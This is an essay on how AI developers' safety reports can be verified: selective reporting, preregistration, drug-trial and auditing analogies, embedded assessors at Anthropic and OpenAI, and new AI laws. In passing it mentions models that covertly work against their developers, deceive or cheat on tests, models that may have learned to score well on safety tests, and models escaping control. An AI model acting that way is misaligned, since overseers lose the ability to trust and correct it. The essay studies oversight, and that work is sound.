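The choice of test version can affect whether a report shows progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI gave its o3 model. When the model had to pick one correct answer per question, it scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. The test's creator, SecureBio, later required both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the easier version because of the result it gave, since SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no improvement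 from o1 to o3, although the ability being tested had grown.

Real versions of a test are rarely independent, because they share questions, testers and flaws. Suppose all five versions give the same result some of the time and are independent otherwise. The table shows what happens when the model is dangerous.

| How often the versions share one result | At least one looks reassuring | All five look reassuring |
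|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% | 0.001% |
| Half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

When test results are correlated, a developer gains less by choosing which ones to report. Five reassuring results, even if honestly reported, are also much less convincing, because one shared flaw could have produced them all.

How much disclosure helps readers depends on what the developer must disclose. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose also that the test versions are independent and that a safe model looks safe on 90% of them.

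| What the developer discloses | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| A reassuring result from the only run | 3% |
| A reassuring result, chosen as the best of five runs | 9% |
| All five results, of which one is reassuring | Over 99% |

A reader who didn't know about the other four runs would estimate 3% in every case. Knowing the number of runs triples that estimate, and knowing their results reverses the conclusion. Requiring developers to state how many runs they made is therefore useful, but much weaker than requiring them to report every run.

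### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

Drug companies have had similar reasons to publish selectively, and researchers have measured the result. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so the company cannot later hide the trial or change what it was meant to measure.

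In 2008, a team led by Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises the results. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 were published. Of the other 36 trials, 11 were published as if the drug had worked and 22 were not published at all. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the true figure was 51%. The articles also made the drugs seem about a third more effective than they were.

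*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains how a failed trial could be published as a success. Some articles left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the main one. Readers would have needed the FDA's files to discover this, because checking the published numbers could not reveal it.

### What trial registration changed

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers record a trial's plan, including the main outcome it will measure, before the trial begins. The American registry opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it until 2004, when leading journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

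In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials that the FDA had not considered positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

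Turner and colleagues list the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive and also show which of them were in a public registry.

| Registry entry | Accurately reported | Unpublished or misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 |
| No | 1 | 6 |

If registration works, it should produce this pattern, but the numbers are small, and some of the unregistered trials may simply be older. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have improved reporting even without the new rules.

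Registration did not stop researchers from changing their outcomes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015 against the trials' registered outcomes or earlier protocols. The articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying so. At least one undeclared discrepancy appeared in 58 of the 67 trials.

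A discrepancy between a trial's registered and published outcomes does not always make the drug look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a main outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies examined the effect on the results and found that the switch favoured a statistically significant result in about half the trials. Some switches replace an important outcome with a more convenient one. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* found switched outcomes in 18% of registered cancer trials. In 11 of 39 switches, researchers replaced a clinical outcome with a surrogate, which measures it indirectly. An AI developer would do something similar if it planned to test whether a model helps people carry out dangerous laboratory work, but reported the model's results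 on a multiple-choice quiz instead.

The rules also lacked enforcement. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the trials had breached. Turner and colleagues report that by 2022 the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines for breaches of the 2007 law. As with the mortgage records, the evidence was available, but few people had both the job of comparing it and the power to act. The comparison took only one to seven hours per trial.

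### What an AI developer would register

A developer that registered its safety tests would file a dated plan before it knew the results. The table lists choices the plan should settle and how a developer could use each one to make a model look safer if the plan left it open.

| Choice to settle in advance | How it could otherwise produce a reassuring result |
|---|---|
| Test versions and number of runs | Publish only the most favourable |
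| Threshold for concern | Raise it after seeing the score |
| Effort, such as tools, attempts and hours | Stop as soon as the model seems to fail |
| Version of the model, and its safeguards | Test only a version trained to refuse |
| Treatment of refusals and invalid answers | Count a refusal as inability |

A registered plan should set a minimum amount of testing effort rather than a fixed amount, because nobody should discount a dangerous ability that testers find by going beyond the plan. Registration is needed mainly to make reassuring results believable.

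Several groups have proposed parts of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to state what evidence would have proved their conclusion wrong, whether they registered this in advance, and how many times they ran each test. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None concretely specified what would have proved its conclusions wrong, and none fully described how testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities. All three predate the standard, so they show what developers chose to include without it.

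Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a fuller procedure in *PREP-Eval*. Evaluators file their goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before they collect data. They then file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for outside audits, with the questions, measures and criteria for success settled in advance.

Proving that the published numbers came from the planned test requires a complete log of the runs as well as the plan. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes a system that records each run as it happens and has an independent service sign the record, so any later change can be detected. The system also records failed and interrupted runs, which shows how many runs took place and how many the researcher kept. Keita and Homan's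 own version, K-Veritas, is already in use.

Researchers have begun to test models in this way:

- *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, fixed its criteria before the researchers contacted any of the models reserved for the final test. After a review, a second version of the plan closed five loopholes in the first. The researchers also ran two Claude models, but left them out of the main totals because the plan had classed that test as exploratory.
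- *CleanScore* (2026), a benchmark audit, includes a rerun of two models that the researchers decided on after seeing the first results. They declared the change in a dated amendment before the rerun, and the paper lists what they had fixed in advance for each analysis.
- *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) kept a log of every request to a model, both before and after the request. The software worked as intended, but the measurements missed the reliability threshold that the researchers had registered, and they reported the failure.

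These studies show that registration and full logs are practical for small teams. None of them involves a developer's own unreleased model, where the temptation to report selectively is probably strongest and a missed threshold could delay a product.

### Tests that change every week

The *CleanScore* audit shows that dated amendments largely address the possible objection that developers revise their tests too often to register them. An amendment must state which results the developer had already seen, because a change made after a bad result deserves more suspicion than one made before. A developer can also reuse most of a plan for its next model.

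A stronger objection is that registration takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025), which favours compulsory registration for AI research, acknowledges that it can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have studied its effects still recommend it. Carro and colleagues consider their procedure unsuitable for tests on very short timelines. But they also note that the UK AI Security Institute uses registration to speed up its own testing, perhaps because a clear plan prevents false starts.

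In a boom, developers lose more from each week of delay, so voluntary registration would probably weaken when it was most needed. Compulsory registration should weaken less, because a dated plan and a signed log do not depend on investors' vigilance, and an assessor can compare them with a system card years later. They also make a misleading report harder to produce, and Povel and colleagues favour that kind of remedy over simply requiring companies to publish more.

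### Plans that reveal secrets

A detailed plan for a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a plan for a commercial model could help a rival. A developer can avoid both problems by filing the plan privately with a trusted body, as Carro and colleagues allow. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party, whose statement appears in the public report.

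A developer could instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone later altered the file, the code would no longer match. But the developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results. To prevent this, the registry would have to show how many plans each developer had filed and require the developer to account for all of them.

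Registering an experiment could still leak information. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, points out that if researchers register an experiment and then publish nothing, their silence may suggest that they found something dangerous. Filing plans privately reduces this risk, but then the public has to trust whoever holds them.

### Trial runs before registration

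The most serious objection is that a developer can run its tests in secret, then register the version that gave the best result. Drug companies cannot easily do this because a trial takes years and needs hundreds of patients, whereas a developer can run an AI test in an afternoon.

One response is to require developers to disclose their trial runs. In the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers report how many versions of the instructions they tried and on which models. Disclosure helps honest developers avoid misleading readers by accident, but a dishonest developer can leave runs out. Carro and colleagues suggest having the plan reviewed as a further deterrent. If a reviewer demands even a small change, any results the developer obtained in secret no longer match the plan, and the developer has to run the test again.

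Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register a test before the model they will use exists. They tried 11 ways of setting up an analysis on 20 models, using two questions with known answers. For one question, the models had to identify AI-written peer reviews, but all the reviews dated from 2020, before such tools were widely available. They counted a setup as a successful manipulation if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. On both questions, about 73% of the manipulations that worked on one model failed on the next. In a trial they had registered themselves, six of seven manipulations failed, which is encouraging, but seven is too few to give a precise rate.

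A developer could similarly register its safety tests before it starts training a model. This would protect less well than in the study, because the developer could try the tests on unfinished versions of the same model, which probably resemble the final one more than another company's next release does. The developer could also train the model to look safe on those tests.

Complete logs would expose such trial runs only if they took place inside the logging system. Keita and Homan acknowledge that runs outside it remain hidden, and that registration reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A developer controls its own computers, so it can always start an unrecorded run. To find one, an assessor would have to inspect the developer's computing records or question its staff.

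## Outside assessors: access, independence and pay

To expose an unrecorded test run, an outside assessor needs access to the developer's records and staff, and must be willing to publish what it finds. Publishing is harder if the developer chose the assessor, pays it or can end its access. The clearest evidence on this problem comes from a trial at polluting factories in India.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

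The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 plants over two years. They moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

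- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, so plants could not reward a favourable report.
- A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The second team also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Even if all the plants that the auditors flagged were over the limit, 52 of every 93 that they passed were too, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report.

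Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so poor equipment or training cannot explain the false reports.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which one mattered most. The auditors also had two advantages that assessors of AI companies lack, because the law required the audits and the regulator had set a numerical limit for each pollutant.

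A boom should weaken this system less than it weakens investors' vigilance. A plant with more orders would gain more from a clean report, but it could only reward its auditor for one with a bribe.

### Why raters may become less accurate in booms

Credit-rating agencies work more like Gujarat's old system, since the companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay them. The agencies have long argued that they stay accurate to protect their reputations. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine when a reputation is worth protecting, and finds that ratings tend to be less accurate in booms.

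An agency gains from careless work by saving on analysts and by approving more securities, which brings in fees. It loses future business if a security that it rated highly later defaults and investors blame the agency. Careless work therefore pays when:

immediate gain > chance of exposure × value of future business

In a boom, fees are high and banks compete for the same analysts, so the immediate gain rises. Few securities default, so the chance of exposure falls. The invented figures below show how this can change an agency's choice.

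| | Ordinary times | Short boom | Lasting boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain from careless work | $1.0 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Chance of exposure | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Value of future business | $15 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Expected loss from careless work | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| More profitable choice | Careful | Careless | Careful |

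The last column reflects one of Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's qualifications. If good conditions are likely to persist, the agency has more future income to protect, so the effect of the boom weakens. Naive investors strengthen the effect because they keep trusting an agency that has become careless.

Mortgage securities offer some support for the theory. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, studied deals issued from 2001 to 2007. After adjusting for the riskiness of the loans, they found that rating standards declined from early 2005 to mid-2007, around the peak of the market. False loan data cannot fully explain the agencies' errors, because deals with visibly riskier loans also did worse than their ratings implied. But the agencies may have been too optimistic about house prices, like many investors, so the decline does not prove that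 they lowered their standards to earn fees.

There is also good evidence that who pays for a rating affects it. In the early 1970s, the agency Moody's charged issuers while its rival S&P still charged investors, and S&P gave lower ratings to the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, 2012) found that this gap disappeared after S&P began charging issuers in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with high expected fees or low credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. The study does not show that the effect grows in a boom.

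Some of the same pressures could affect an AI assessor that charges nothing. AI companies can hire away its best researchers, and they can offer more when money is plentiful. Serious accidents are also rare, so an assessor that overlooks a dangerous fault may never suffer any damage to its reputation. Nobody appears to have measured either effect on AI assessors.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors with secure access to confidential information verify the leading developers' claims about safety and security. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would probably have more work if it were adopted.

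The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole company and assume less. The last two columns of the table are inferences from these descriptions and are most tentative for AAL-3.

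| Level | Status in January 2026 | Misreporting it should catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Best existing practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI | Inflated scores and safeguards that fail when the auditor tests them | Results that the company left out |
| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Omitted results that remain in the company's records; broken procedures | Runs that nobody recorded; altered records |
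| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Some gaps and alterations in the records | A well-organised deception |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Any deception large enough to matter | Honest mistakes that nobody thought to look for |

In the invented example, the developer's model refuses at least 98% of harmful requests on four test sets but only 20% on a fifth. An AAL-1 auditor might discover the weakness by running a similar attack, but would not know that the developer had already found it. An AAL-2 auditor could find the fifth result in the developer's files and see that the system card omitted it. If the developer had run that test on an unrecorded machine, an auditor might need AAL-3 or AAL-4 to discover it.

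Selective reporting therefore makes AAL-2 much more useful than AAL-1. Even AAL-4 cannot rule out an error like the one in Anthropic's training process, which the company itself missed for a long time.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to state the conditions they depend on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Audits could go out of date faster in a boom if well-funded rivals release models more often.

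The proposal addresses several of the same problems as the Gujarat trial. It recommends standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also recommends a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This body comes closest to Gujarat's second team, though it would need to repeat some of the auditors' work as well as inspect their paperwork. The proposal is less specific about pay, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

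### What METR found at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports, a point Boero also stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

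METR's first major findings since the announcement come from a study it had already begun, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR also interviewed researchers, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

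In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private report, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

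The public statement was probably true, but it would have fit a speed-up of 1.3 equally well, which would have been much less alarming. Whether this counts as misreporting depends on how much the difference would have mattered to a reader. Someone who could read only the public report could not have noticed the difference.

METR remained uncertain despite its access. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. But they would not have been surprised if the models were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. An assessor can show that a company's wording is too confident even when it cannot give a precise answer itself.

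METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

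These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. They are weaker evidence that METR would stay independent, or that Anthropic would tolerate the criticism, if much more money were at stake, because none of the criticisms appears to have prevented a release.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

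The assessors have narrower access than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) calls the assessors credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but argues that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. The table shows what each assessor will do.

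| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a second study of monitoring is planned |
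| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller study intended for 2027 |

Transluce's project could be especially useful for checking system cards. Its staff will see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the safety documentation that draws on them. They could therefore notice that a test was too weak, or that a summary left out a bad result. But OpenAI chooses which tests they see, so they could still miss an omitted result from a test they were not shown.

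Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. The paper adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because its causes arose much earlier in development.

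Access to staff is limited too. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

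Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings. But suppose an employee tells Apollo that the company ran a test five times and published one result. If the records of the other four runs are missing, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the omission. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the allegation.

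### How the arrangements compare with Gujarat

Neither company's arrangement meets most of the conditions that the researchers created in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat trial | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | A central pool | METR takes no fee | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
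| Who sets the scope? | The audit rules | METR chose its methods in the August to October study, but Anthropic could decline requests | Agreed with OpenAI, which can decline requests |
| Who can end it? | The plants could not | Anthropic | Short fixed terms; any extension needs OpenAI's agreement |
| Who repeats the work? | A second team | No announced second team | No announced second team |
| What has the public seen? | Compared results from both systems | Two METR reports in November, one heavily redacted | The terms, but apparently no findings yet |

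The arrangements are strongest on pay. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It raises money from donors instead, and for 2026 it sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work (METR, 2025). As with Gujarat's central pool, a developer cannot offer more of this money in return for a more favorable report.

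An assessor that refuses a fee still depends on the developer for access, and a harsh report might make access harder to get next time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies shaped its process and its pushback on redactions, and that it left out some criticism. This is unusually direct evidence that refusing a fee does not make an assessor fully independent.

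Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an accountant.

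The objection about authority is sound. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The stronger claim that METR is no check at all fits poorly with the disagreements METR has published with Anthropic, two of which appeared after Gyges wrote. Social ties are hard to avoid while so few people have the expertise. Assigning assessors at random would stop a developer from choosing the one with the closest ties, though it would not remove the ties themselves.

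### Why companies redact

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents outside assessors as the answer, since they can see the evidence and publish their reasoning. The argument is sensible but works only if readers can judge the assessors' conclusions without seeing the evidence themselves.

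METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, whereas it describes only narrow redactions for the embedded team. It said the redactions removed details that could help other developers move faster.

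Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have reached a different conclusion.

The main protection for readers is METR's right to disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Disclosing redactions prevents the problem Dye identified, in which readers cannot tell whether a silent company is withholding anything, but readers still do not learn what the hidden evidence shows.

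Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to it. The committee has power over the company and could act on a result that the public never sees. Whether it would do so under commercial pressure is unknown.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow such delays because publishing a working attack too early helps criminals. A delay is harder to justify for a false sentence in a system card, because correcting it takes little time and customers may rely on it in the meantime. A fixed deadline for each type of problem would be safer than an open-ended right to ask for more time.

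### What a boom could change

Like regulators, assessors who do not trade shares have no direct reason to relax their scrutiny when investors become optimistic. But developers choose the assessors and control their access, so a boom could still weaken that scrutiny indirectly.

More information becomes commercially sensitive when rivals have the money to copy it quickly, so developers may redact more. Each week an assessor spends on a model also costs the developer more, which gives it a reason to offer shorter visits or a narrower scope. Six weeks may be enough to review a sample of OpenAI's tests, but probably not to reconstruct how the company chose them.

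A boom can also make an assessor a valuable takeover target. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. That refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an assessor with investors may want to sell itself to a company it assesses, even if it does the assessment for free. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developers they evaluate. Barring developers from buying their assessors for some years after an assessment would address the conflict of interest created by a possible sale.

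Few people inside the developers are responsible for continuing scrutiny between an assessor's visits. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve safety frameworks they studied scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most companies also scored zero on having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, although Anthropic scored 75%. An internal audit team could preserve the test records that an outside assessor will need later, but it cannot replace the assessor because it works for the company.

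### What a second team could check

Repeat checks would be the easiest of Gujarat's conditions to add, because a developer could keep its chosen assessor. Suppose a system card and its supporting reports contain 200 factual claims, and the first assessor wrongly approves ten of them. A second team that rechecks 40 claims at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An assessor who expects this has a reason to be careful even if an accident is unlikely to expose their mistakes.

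Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and few organisations can assess them, so researchers would have too few cases to identify a lenient assessor reliably. A lottery could still choose which qualified organisation leads each assessment and which one repeats part of it. A central fund could pay both enough to compete for staff during a boom.

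*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a deeper objection to treating this work as auditing. Companies do not yet make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that someone could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Two teams could therefore disagree even if both were careful and honest.

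The objection applies much less to the facts behind those judgements. Two competent teams may disagree on whether a model is safe, but they should agree on how many times the developer ran a test, which version of the model it used, what score it recorded and whether the system card reports that score. If developers have to open their records to both teams, repeat checks could therefore deter false or selective reporting of results even before researchers agree on how to interpret them.

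## Legal duties, penalties and insiders who speak up

An outside assessor can see a developer's records only if the developer agrees, but a law can impose duties on every developer, including those that would never invite an assessor. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the safety reports of leading AI developers. These laws penalise some false reports, but they mostly don't make anyone responsible for finding them, and the American fines are very small.

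### Who must publish what

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026.

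The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's voluntary code of practice shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the act still applies to Meta.

The state columns below summarise large developers' duties under the enacted texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU column combines the AI Act with the code's safety chapter.

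| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed |
| Confidential filings | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Framework and a full report on each model |
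| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who can inspect under the law | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor the developer hires | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer can put the required information about a new model in its system card, so the card is becoming a legal document as well as a voluntary one.

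### What counts as a false report

All three states ban developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The word "misleading" seems broad enough to cover some selective reporting. Large developers must also summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, so leaving out a bad result could break two rules.

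But the ban covers few subjects. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

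The ban therefore does not cover an inflated score on a programming test. It probably does not cover the misleading system card in the invented example either, because the model there helps people who spread a cyberattack over several messages, and a person is directing those attacks. The same sentence in the card could have broken the law if the omitted test had concerned biological weapons.

The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A false sentence that an employee copied from an outdated draft might qualify, though a court could ask whether it was reasonable to publish it without checking. The exemption protects honest developers from being punished for every error, but it makes cases harder to bring because the company holds the evidence of what its staff knew.

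The ban also covers smaller developers of frontier models, but the fines in all three laws apply only to large ones. A start-up that has trained a frontier model and earns $400 million a year could break the ban without risking a fine under these laws.

The EU rules concentrate on what developers tell regulators. The Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The AI Act has no equivalent ban aimed at false or misleading public statements about a model's risks.

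### Who could discover a violation

California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new AI office receive confidential summaries, but neither law lets them enter a developer's premises or test its models. State attorneys general can usually demand documents when they investigate, but something must first make them suspicious enough to open an investigation. New York's office can add reporting requirements without a new law. California's agency has no such general power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

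Illinois comes closest to verification. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The annual audit must cover the whole section of the law that contains the ban on false statements. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. A diligent auditor could compare the claims in a system card with the original test results.

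It is unclear whether auditors will go that far. They must report whether the developer "substantially complied", and an auditor might consider it enough to check that the right procedures exist. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment can't depend on the result and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The state receives only a redacted report.

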